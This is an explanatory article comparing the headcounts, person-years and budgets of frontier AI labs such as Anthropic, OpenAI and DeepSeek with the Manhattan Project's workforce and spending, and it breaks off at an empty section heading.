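# Staff size and budget of frontier AI labs compared with nuclear weapons programs

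## What is being compared, and what "size" means

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains AI models that are at or near the best of their time. A bomb program is everything a state organises to obtain nuclear weapons, from supplying uranium to assembling the finished weapon. The best known is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who write about AI policy often compare the labs with it.

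A frontier AI lab is much smaller than the Manhattan Project by staff but can be larger by budget. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026), a news item on the company's stock-market prospectus. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to put the project's peak workforce at 125,310, about 24 times as many. It gives the project's total cost as $2 billion in 1945 dollars, or around $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Anthropic alone must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 under contracts that are mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on a later version of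 the prospectus.

The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The results conflict partly because labs and bomb programs divide up their work differently, and partly because "size" can mean several things.

### Who does what in a bomb program

A nuclear weapons program starts with mining and refining uranium ore, usually done by a mining company under contract or a state enterprise. Much of the Manhattan Project's ore came from a Belgian company's mine in the Congo. Large, purpose-built industrial plants then produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. In the United States, private firms built and ran these plants for the army, with DuPont at Hanford in Washington State and several companies, including Union Carbide, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Meanwhile, a laboratory designs the weapon. The Manhattan Project's design laboratory was Los Alamos in New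 Mexico, which the University of California managed and which produced no fissile material. The last stage is assembly, which Los Alamos staff did for the first bombs and the United States later moved to separate factories.

These stages need very different numbers of people. On the monthly employment graph that Wellerstein reproduces, construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford peaks in early 1944, after which running the plants becomes the main work. Los Alamos and its associated sites, with perhaps two thousand people, are barely visible. The graph shows contractor employment, so the 125,310 people were paid by contractors that the army hired, but historians still count them as Manhattan Project staff.

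### Who does what in frontier AI

A lab's own scientists and engineers do the research. They choose how to build a model, gather data for it and test ideas in smaller experiments. Other industries supply the compute, which is the computing capacity needed to develop, train and run AI models. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, Google and Amazon design their own, and specialist manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them. The chips are housed and powered in data centres, which usually belong to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing. Lab staff train the model on these rented machines. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it continues for as long as people use the model.

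A frontier lab can rely heavily on other companies for its infrastructure, as Anthropic does. Cloud companies own the data centres and chips on which its models run (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Even under Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for data centres of its own, outside partners would find the land and power and manage the buildings, with Anthropic as the tenant. By 2025, all frontier AI companies had entered into compute partnerships with the big cloud firms (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind differs from other labs in that its parent company designs chips and owns data centres.

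A lab's payroll covers research, training and sales, but leaves out most of the physical work. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the few people who can design and train frontier models as the tip of a very large pyramid. The people below them serve the models, maintain the data centres and integrate AI into industry and government.

Adding the AI supply chain's whole workforce to the labs' own would overstate their size, because the chain serves many customers, whereas Hanford made plutonium for only one. The research group Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation worldwide. Any count that includes suppliers' workers therefore depends on what share of them is attributed to the labs. Spending is also hard to compare, because labs spend money on inference,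 or running their models for users, and a bomb program has no equivalent. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Some of that compute was used to serve paying customers.

### Measures of staff and money

Peak headcount is the largest number of people on a project at any one time. Cumulative headcount is the number of people who ever worked on it. A person-year is one person's work for one year. Person-years are the unit to use when comparing projects of different lengths, because neither headcount measures how long people stayed.

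Operating expenses are the running costs of a period, such as pay or rented compute. Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, such as buildings and chips. Accountants spread that cost over the asset's life as depreciation, so adding capital expenditure to operating expenses that include depreciation can count the same building twice. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over future years, and is not yet spending. Share of GDP is spending divided by the size of the national economy in the same period. It measures the burden on the country that paid for a project, but is a poor measure of what the money bought.

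These measures can differ widely for the same project. A hypothetical four-year project employs 2,000 people in the first year, 10,000 in the second while it builds a plant, 6,000 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth. It replaces the worker in every post once a year. Its peak headcount is 10,000, and it uses 20,000 person-years of labor. Its cumulative headcount is 30,000, because it hires 10,000 people to fill the posts initially and then 20,000 replacements.

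At $100,000 per person-year, pay totals $2 billion. Other running costs are $1 billion a year, and the plant costs $4 billion, all spent in the second year. Total spending is therefore $10 billion. In its last month the project also signs a ten-year supply contract worth $20 billion, and a headline writer who adds this to the spending will call it a $30 billion project. If GDP is $1 trillion a year, the project's spending equals 0.6% of GDP in the second year and 0.25% on average.

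Now suppose a supplier builds and runs the plant and leases it to the project. The project itself employs 2,000 people throughout. The supplier charges only what the plant and its workers cost, $5.2 billion, in four equal yearly payments.

| Measure | Project builds and runs the plant | Project leases the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Peak headcount | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Person-years | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Cumulative headcount | 30,000 | 10,000 |
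| Operating expenses, without depreciation | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $4 billion | none |
| Total spending | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Highest yearly share of GDP | 0.6% | 0.25% |
| Commitments at the end | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The same number of people build and run the same plant for the same money, but the project's own figures no longer include four-fifths of the peak workforce. The project covers the supplier's costs through rent but doesn't count the supplier's workers as its staff. The boundary of a project separates the people and costs counted as part of it from those it buys from outside. In this example, moving the boundary changes every staff figure but not total spending.

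Real figures vary about as widely. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310, but the project had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein cautions that a hire may not always be a new person. Several totals for Anthropic's commitments appeared within three weeks. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with leased chips included. According to EconoTimes, the amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion for all purchase and lease obligations, while the company's actual expense for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion.

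### Why people make the comparison

One reason for the comparison is to judge how many states or firms could build frontier AI. The question became pressing for governments in June 2026, when the United States required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that countries without a frontier developer can run and govern models at home but cannot train them at the leaders' pace, because frontier costs grow two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year and two countries control about 90% of the relevant computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that allied states pool their funds to meet the same expense. Headcounts alone might suggest that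 more countries could compete, since many could pay five thousand engineers.

The other reason for the comparison is to work out what a government-run AI project would require. Gibbons (2026), who thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, describes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* how widely this one has spread in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

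In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a US government project that would pool private companies' compute and spend about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's share was 0.4%, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and Apollo's was 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They assumed political support and ample investment, so the estimate concerns chips and electricity and is not a forecast that a government will try.

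Staff numbers matter to a government for a different reason, secrecy. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that a state project would have to vet its people, that a standard background check can take months or years, and that by some counts nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Cumulative headcount is probably the most relevant number for secrecy, because people who leave take what they know with them. The strictest rules might still cover only a small group. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in a lab does not require direct access to the full frontier model's weights, the files someone would need to copy to steal the model.

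In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) rejects the analogy because private finance drives AI but did not drive the bomb. He passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Staff and budgets can still be compared, but this objection affects how to interpret the budgets, since a wartime treasury was buying a weapon and a lab's investors expect their money back.

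Some people who compare sizes see frontier AI as the work of small organisations, since a company with a few thousand employees or fewer can train a leading model. Others say frontier AI already outspends the Manhattan Project. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), for instance, puts the capital committed to AI infrastructure in the high hundreds of billions of dollars over five years, more than the bomb cost when adjusted for inflation. Still others compare a lab to Los Alamos alone, and compare chip makers, data centres and power companies to Oak Ridge and Hanford.

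## The Manhattan Project's workforce and spending

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from August 1942 until the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over at the end of 1946, more than a year after the bombing of Japan. Some published totals stop in August or December 1945 and others run to the end of 1946, so they can differ even when they are based on the same records.

### From building the plants to running them

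The Manhattan District, the army unit in charge of the project, wrote a secret history of its work. The volume on personnel gives monthly employment figures for its contractors from April 1944. All 36 volumes are now online in the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, though some have passages removed.

| Month | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
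| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

Construction workers made up two-thirds of the workforce at its June 1944 peak. Their number had reached 90,000 in April, nearly all of them at Oak Ridge, which had 46,600 at its peak, and Hanford, which had about 44,000. As crews finished the buildings, the balance shifted, and from November 1944 more people ran the plants and laboratories than built them. Many construction workers took jobs in operation and maintenance when their own work ended.

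Operating and research staff peaked in May 1945. Japan surrendered in August, and in September the project had 14,000 fewer people than the month before. Wellerstein blames the long decline that followed on uncertainty about the project's future while Congress argued over who should control atomic energy. Employment reached its low of 36,950 in October 1946.

### Hires and people

The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five times its peak headcount, because turnover was high. Its contractors recorded more than 560,000 departures over the same period. In the spring of 1944, Hanford lost an average of 20% of its construction workers each month. Keeping 44,000 posts filled at that rate would take about 8,800 hires a month. Hanford hired more than 9,000 people in the month to 20 December 1943, while it was still growing. Oak Ridge lost 17% of its construction workers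 a month in early 1944. Plant operators stayed longer. At the Oak Ridge plant that Tennessee Eastman ran, monthly turnover was 6.6% in early 1945.

At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. About a quarter of those who resigned cited their own illness, and the Manhattan District traced one in four of these illnesses to excessive dust. Only 2% complained about wages, but pay may have mattered more than that suggests, because workers wanted overtime. When DuPont cut Hanford's construction week from 58 hours to 48 in August 1943, turnover among electricians and steamfitters rose sharply. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, ordered a 54-hour week in September, after which turnover fell and recruitment improved.

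Wellerstein read the figure of 610,000 off a bar chart of "hires and terminations", so someone who left and came back is counted twice. This must have happened often, because the army set up exit-interview offices at its main sites to persuade people who were quitting to return or to take another job on the project. When one contractor no longer needed workers, the offices also sent them to another that did. After the war, a similar clearing house moved scientists and technicians from plants and laboratories that were closing to Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Chicago.

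Nobody seems to know how many were repeat hires. If one in five was, 610,000 hires would mean 488,000 people. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* nevertheless gives "well over 600,000 people", while another National Park Service page gives "over 500,000". The lower figure is safer, though it is probably based on hires too.

The count to August 1945 is even less certain. Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 by assuming that the project replaced 17% of its workforce every month, a rate he chose because it roughly reproduces the known total of hires. The real rate varied widely, from much lower among plant operators to about 42% in one month of late 1945 among construction workers at Oak Ridge. "Up to half a million" is a fair summary for the wartime project if read as an upper limit.

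### Person-years

The monthly employment figures from April 1944 to August 1945 add up to 1,871,814 person-months, or about 156,000 person-years. About 75,000 of those person-years went into construction and 81,000 into operation and research.

Large-scale recruiting began in 1943, so a simple way to estimate employment before April 1944 is to assume that it rose in a straight line from zero in January 1943 to 121,639 in April 1944.

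| Period | Arithmetic | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| January 1943 to March 1944 | average of 56,765 people for 15 months | 71,000 |
| April to December 1944 | 1,068,954 person-months ÷ 12 | 89,000 |
| January to August 1945 | 802,860 person-months ÷ 12 | 67,000 |
| Total | | 227,000 |

Starting the line in August 1942 would raise the first figure to 96,000 and the total to about 252,000. Spending provides a rough check. The project spent $1,208 million between April 1944 and August 1945, or about $7,750 per person-year. At that rate, the $546 million it had spent before then corresponds to about 70,000 person-years. This favors the lower total, though the close agreement is partly luck because the mix of wages and equipment changed over time. A reasonable range for contractors' staff is 225,000 to 250,000 person-years, or only about half a year of work for each of the 485,000 hires.

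### Soldiers, contractors and suppliers

The monthly figures exclude the army's own personnel. Enlisted strength peaked at 4,976 on 1 November 1945, long after the contractors' peak, and the army never authorized more than 699 officers for the project. Most of the enlisted personnel were scientists and technicians, and the rest included military police, service troops and women in clerical jobs. The army had created a Special Engineer Detachment in May 1943 so that drafted technical staff could continue their work in uniform. The navy also lent about 145 officers, mainly engineers for Tennessee Eastman. Soldiers made up a far larger share of the staff at Los Alamos, which had more than 2,100 enlisted men and women by November 1945.

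When the army handed over the Manhattan Project in January 1947, contractors employed about 37,800 of its workers and the government directly employed 3,950 civilians. The other 1,942 were soldiers, 254 of them officers. An internet forum thread, *How many employees on Manhattan Project?*, quotes these figures from the official history by Hewlett and Anderson. Contractors therefore employed about 87% of the workforce, even after nearly all the construction workers had left. Their share was probably higher at the wartime peak.

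A few companies dominated the project. DuPont drew many of its senior staff at Hanford from its other businesses. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak company, ran the Y-12 electromagnetic plant with as many as 22,500 people. Union Carbide's chemicals subsidiary ran the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant and had 6,921 employees at Oak Ridge at the end of 1946.

Private firms employed these people, but the government bore the cost. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the army reimbursed a company's costs and paid it a set fee on top. Companies with such contracts needed the War Department's approval for their wage schedules, and any salary above $9,000 a year went to Groves and the Under Secretary of War for approval. This is some reason to count contractors' employees as the project's own staff.

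According to the Manhattan District, its peak count covers construction contractors and the supply, operating and research contractors on fixed-fee terms, so it would leave out a firm that sold the project pumps or valves at a set price. The army also listed the contractors and subcontractors it helped to keep men out of the draft, which gives an idea of how many firms took part. The list has more than 300 entries in 31 states, the District of Columbia and Canada, and includes makers of gears, wire cloth, steel castings and laboratory glass as well as the large operating companies. Some suppliers did little else while the project lasted, but it was a small part of production for manufacturers such as Chrysler and Allis-Chalmers.

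*The Manhattan Project*, a history from the American veterans' group Veterans Breakfast Club, suggests that subcontracted workers supplying raw materials probably outnumbered the 125,000 direct staff. This guess is plausible but not based on a count. The totals also exclude uranium miners in the Congo and the staff of outside electricity suppliers.

### Where the money went

Brookings, an American research institute, took the project's costs to the end of 1945 from Hewlett and Anderson's official history. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) also gives that history's split between "plant" and "operations". Amounts here are not adjusted for inflation.

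| Site or activity | Cost to end of 1945 | Share of total | Portion classed as plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, total | $1,188,352,000 | 63% | 74% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | $512,166,000 | 27% | 89% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic | $477,631,000 | 25% | 63% |
| – Headquarters and central utilities | $155,951,000 | 8% | 65% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | $26,932,000 | 1% | 44% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | $15,672,000 | 1% | 68% |
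| Hanford | $390,124,000 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials | $103,369,000 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | $74,055,000 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | $69,681,000 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37,255,000 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | $26,768,000 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,889,604,000 | 100% | 73% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which existed to make fissile material, accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos cost less than a fifth as much as Hanford. "Special operating materials" were mostly uranium, along with highly refined graphite, fluorine and other supplies for the whole project.

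Nearly three-quarters of the total went on plant. The official history does not define the term, but Wellerstein thinks it most likely means construction and other one-off purchases, with wages, electricity and other daily costs counted as operations. It cannot mean buildings alone, because 91% of spending on other research and development is classed as plant. The figures for K-25 and Y-12 fit what each facility needed. K-25 was very expensive to build, while Y-12 cost almost as much overall but needed over three times as much as K-25 for operations.

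Histories of the project also give a larger total of $2,191,458,000, which runs to the end of 1946 and includes $281 million spent that year. An account might run that long because, as the Veterans Breakfast Club explains, the weapons program was not quite the same thing as the army district that ran it, and the district kept control until January 1947. The historian Stan Norris reproduces the monthly figures behind this total in a comment on Wellerstein's article.

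| Year | Spending |
|---|---|
| 1942, from August | $16,122,000 |
| 1943 | $344,587,000 |
| 1944 | $939,395,000 |
| 1945 | $610,311,000 |
| 1946 | $281,043,000 |
| Total | $2,191,458,000 |

Excluding 1946, the monthly list totals $1,910 million, about $21 million more than the costs by site. The list's first entry, $15 million that went to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency behind the earlier research, may account for most of the difference. Monthly spending was highest in August 1944, at $111 million, two months after employment peaked.

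Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* states that Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. But the monthly figures show that the project had spent about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and passed $2.1 billion only in the second half of 1946.

### Why the project was so large

When the army took over, nobody knew which way of making fissile material would work on an industrial scale, so the army pursued several at once. The Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) gives four of them a chapter each in its history of the project.

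Three of these methods enrich uranium. A bomb needs uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of the natural metal and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate it by its slightly lower mass. Y-12 sent beams of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the lighter atoms' paths more sharply so that operators could collect them separately. K-25 pumped a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more easily. S-50 held a liquid uranium compound between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter molecules drifted towards the hot wall.

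The other method makes plutonium. Hanford's reactors, then called piles, turned some of the ordinary uranium in their fuel into plutonium, and chemical plants extracted it. Clinton Laboratories had tested the process on a smaller scale. The heavy water plants were a backup in case graphite proved unsuitable for slowing neutrons in the reactors.

The three enrichment plants cost $1,005 million, or 53% of all spending to the end of 1945. Hanford and Clinton Laboratories together cost $417 million, or 22%. Some subtraction shows how much the parallel routes added:

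| Hypothetical project | Costs removed | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium only | Y-12, K-25, S-50 and heavy water | $857 million |
| Enriched uranium only | Hanford, Clinton Laboratories and heavy water | $1,446 million |

Pursuing only plutonium would have cut the Manhattan Project's cost by more than half. The saving might have been larger still, because much of Oak Ridge's spending on utilities served the enrichment plants. Pursuing only uranium would have saved about a quarter. Either choice would have roughly halved peak construction employment, which was split almost equally between Oak Ridge and Hanford. A plutonium-only project would also have avoided Y-12's workforce, which at its peak made up about a third of all operations and research staff.

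The savings are clear only in hindsight. If the army had backed only plutonium and the reactors had failed, it would have had no bomb in 1945. The three enrichment plants also worked together in the last months of the war. S-50 and K-25 enriched uranium part of the way and Y-12 finished it, so removing one plant would have delayed the others' output.

Haste increased the cost as well. The Allies feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so the army started building factories while scientists were still working out the processes. The Manhattan District attributes its labor problems partly to repeated expansions of the program, each of which created sudden demand for new kinds of worker. From June 1944 the project had first claim on labor anywhere in the country. When it was short 2,500 electricians that summer, the War Department and the electricians' union arranged for other employers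 to lend theirs for ninety days at a time. Officials could also overrule employers in other urgent war industries who refused to release machinists and toolmakers.

No company sold enriched uranium or plutonium in 1942, so the project also had to build the factories and, because it chose remote sites, the towns around them. The construction camp at Hanford housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The project paid for bus services, nursery schools and bowling alleys to keep people from leaving. At the end of 1946 Roane-Anderson, the company that managed the town of Oak Ridge, still had 2,948 employees, more than Clinton Laboratories.

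J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists had been essential, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein, who quotes him, argues that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research. The project's costs support Wellerstein's argument, although the factories depended on research that cost much less.

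### What the money had produced by August 1945

The project had produced four nuclear devices, by Brookings' count. The United States tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, dropped Little Boy on Hiroshima on 6 August and Fat Man on Nagasaki on 9 August, and did not use the fourth. Little Boy contained enriched uranium, while the test device and Fat Man contained plutonium, so both methods of producing bomb fuel had worked.

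Brookings' total for the project excludes some of the cost of using the bombs, namely the Army Air Forces' program to modify 46 B-29 bombers, train their crews and support them on the Pacific island of Tinian. That program cost less than half of one percent as much as the bomb project. Developing and building the B-29 fleet cost about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club, considerably more than the bomb. The United States spent about three times as much on tanks for the war as on the bomb project.

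The $1.75 billion spent by the end of August 1945 works out to about $440 million for each of four devices. This average is misleading because most of the money had bought plants that could continue to produce fissile material. Speed also mattered more than economy in using that material. After the July test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking Little Boy's uranium into several bombs of the more efficient Fat Man type, but Groves refused because it would take time. The cost of one more bomb in 1945 is hard to establish because, as Wellerstein found, nobody seems to have kept accounts in that form.

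## The view that frontier AI is built by small organisations

People who hold this view judge a project by how many people it has to recruit. Their best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that released the models V3 and R1 around the start of 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models for mathematics and programming. DeepSeek probably had fewer than 200 employees, which would make the Manhattan Project's workforce at its peak more than 600 times as large.

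Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds part of this view. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that "talent density beats talent mass," a remark quoted in a profile of Anthropic by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research service. He said he would rather have a hundred very able and committed people than a thousand with only two hundred that good. The larger group has more talent, but he thought its members would trust each other less and need more rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs his company in a similar way. 姜 (2026), in *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？*, a Chinese report on DeepSeek's hiring, quotes a person close to the company who said that more than a hundred people could share one technical document and see what everyone else was doing.

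A research team can also stay small as its training runs grow, because it can make a run ten times larger mostly by renting more chips, and much of its code stays the same. To make more plutonium, DuPont needed more reactors and more people to build and operate them. Data centres also need people to build and run them, but the lab need not employ those people.

On this view, more actors should be able to build frontier AI than could build a nuclear bomb, because it takes fewer people. If a few hundred or a few thousand people can build a frontier model, many governments and firms could assemble such a team. Hardly any country could have assembled the workforce of the Manhattan Project, which had first claim on American labor during the war.

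Headcounts can support only the first step of this argument. The argument also depends on the team being able to buy everything else it needs, which Amodei does not accept. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that China's access to chips would largely decide whether it could match the United States in AI, and he wanted the American government to restrict that access.

### How many people the labs employ

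Anthropic and two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, have disclosed their headcounts in share prospectuses. Figures for other labs come mostly from journalists, who often rely on unnamed sources. The technology news site The Information reported the early figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2023. The most recent reported figure for OpenAI is about 4,500 staff, in March 2026. It comes from two people who also told the Financial Times that the company was aiming for about 8,000 by the end of the year (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*).

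DeepSeek does not disclose its headcount. Media reports put it below 200 in 2025, according to Сизов (2026) in *DeepSeek планує подвоїти штат співробітників*, a Ukrainian news item that draws on Bloomberg. 梦晨 (2026), in *DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗*, gives 300 to 500 for September 2026. An investor told 白鲸实验室 that the company wanted to reach 1,000 in 2026 (*DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人*, 2026). The same article estimates the staff of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and gives Zhipu's headcount from its prospectus.

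Meta's AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had just under 3,000 people in October 2025 after cutting about 600 jobs, according to CNBC.

| Lab | Date | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| | Late 2023 | 300 | The Information |
| | End of 2024 | about 940 | Prospectus, via EconoTimes |
| | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Prospectus, via EconoTimes |
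| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| | Late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Unnamed sources, via Tetley |
| | End of 2026 | about 8,000 | Target, via Tetley |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | October 2025 | just under 3,000 | CNBC |
| Zhipu | 2025 | 883 | Prospectus, via 白鲸实验室 |
| | 2026 | about 1,000 | Estimate, via 白鲸实验室 |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | 385 | Prospectus |
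| DeepSeek | 2025 | under 200 | Media estimates, via Сизов |
| | September 2026 | 300 to 500 | Estimate by 梦晨 |
| | End of 2026 | 1,000 | Target, via 白鲸实验室 |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | about 300 | Estimate by 白鲸实验室 |
| Mistral | Late 2025 | several hundred | Press estimates |

Google DeepMind and xAI are missing because their headcounts are hard to establish. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, publishes a figure only for the whole group. xAI's headcount depends heavily on whether it includes the data labellers on its payroll, since other labs often use contractors for that work.

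The latest figures in the table add up to about 15,000 people, although they come from different dates. Even if Google DeepMind and xAI employed another 10,000 between them, the total would be a fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak headcount.

The figures for DeepSeek are hard to reconcile. The person who spoke to 姜 in June 2026 said the staff had never exceeded 200, so the company would have had to add at least a hundred people in about ten weeks to reach the range given for September. That is possible, since it was hiring quickly, but the September range comes from a passing remark in an article about job openings. Growing from 200 to 1,000 within the year would be a fivefold increase. For the period when DeepSeek built V3 and R1, "probably under 200" seems reasonable, and no available figure is reliable enough for a more exact estimate.

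The labs look even smaller when measured in person-years. If Anthropic's staff grew linearly between the dates in the table, taking late 2023 as the end of the year, the company used about 6,300 person-years between the start of 2023 and September 2026. If it grew by a steady percentage, the total is about 5,100. Either total is between 2% and 3% of the 225,000 to 250,000 person-years that contractors' staff spent on the Manhattan Project. DeepSeek began in mid-2023 and published V3 in December 2024. Even with 200 people from its first day, it would have used fewer than 300 person-years by then. These totals exclude work done by suppliers and the growing amount done by AI agents.

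### Researchers, engineers and everyone else

A lab's headcount includes people who sell its products, negotiate with governments and run its offices. An estimate of how many people it takes to build a model should exclude them.

Few labs publish a breakdown of their staff by role. In their 2025 prospectuses, Zhipu and MiniMax each reported that about three-quarters of their employees worked in research and development. More than half of DeepSeek's staff worked on algorithms before its expansion, according to the person 姜 quotes. If between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's employees do research or engineering, that is roughly 2,700 to 4,000 people. The lower figure seems more likely, because Anthropic sells to many more businesses than the Chinese labs do and needs staff to serve them.

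This still overestimates the number of people who train models, since "research and development" usually includes the engineers who write a company's apps. The core group can be very small. In 2025 Meta gave responsibility for its next large model to TBD Lab, a team of a few dozen researchers and engineers within a unit of about 3,000. Some specialities are small across the whole industry. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

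It is harder to say which of the other staff a lab could do without. OpenAI's planned recruits would work mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connects the plan with a push to sell to businesses. A government that wanted a model only for its own use would not need the salespeople, but it would need many of the engineers to keep thousands of chips working during training and then run the finished model.

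### Counting names on model reports

Labs often publish a technical report with a new model, and the report's author list is a second way to measure the size of the team. Anyone can check this list, unlike a headcount from an unnamed source.

| Model | Report published | Names listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 31 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | 14 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 68 |
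| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | October 2023 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.0 (Google) | December 2023 | more than 900 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | more than 500 |
| V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | about 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | July 2025 | more than 3,000 |

Google's list has fifteen times as many names as DeepSeek's, but much of that difference comes from who gets credit. Google described Gemini as an effort across the whole company and credited people in its research, cloud and search divisions as well as Google DeepMind. The lists also cover different amounts of work. The Gemini 2.5 report describes a family of models that handle text, images, sound and video, while DeepSeek's V3 was a single model for text.

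An author list can overstate the size of a team. DeepSeek divides the names in the V3 report into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, and only about 140 of the roughly 200 are in research and engineering. The list also includes people marked as having already left, so it is closer to a cumulative headcount than a peak one. It fits estimates that the company had fewer than 200 employees, but only if DeepSeek credited nearly everyone who worked there.

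Part-time contributors inflate the lists further. Meta set unusually clear thresholds for Llama 3. A "core contributor" had worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project, and a "contributor" for at least a fifth. If a one-year project had 200 core contributors and 300 contributors, and all of them worked only the minimum, its report would list 500 people for about 193 person-years of work (133 from core contributors and 60 from contributors).

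The lists also rarely include the cloud company's technicians or labellers at outside firms, and they never include people whose earlier research the team used. Fourteen people wrote the LLaMA paper, but they worked at a company that already had its own data centres, research clusters and engineers to maintain them. Labs also change their rules for listing authors. Meta's list grew from 14 names to more than 500 in seventeen months because the project was larger and probably because the company credited people more generously, and nobody outside Meta can separate the two effects.

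For these reasons, author lists are a poor way to rank labs by size, but they are more useful for finding out who the people are. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced where the more than 200 people credited on five DeepSeek papers had studied and worked. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent some time at an American institution, often only a year. About thirty people appeared on all five papers, which suggests a stable core inside a larger group that changed from one project to the next.

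Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States could not assume that the best researchers would keep coming. Their findings also support the view that small teams are enough, because DeepSeek did not have to recruit a few famous scientists from abroad. Liang had told a Chinese outlet in a 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas. But China trains more AI researchers than almost any other country. A country with a few good computer science departments would have far fewer people to choose from, even if it needed only 200.

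### Why the small labs are growing

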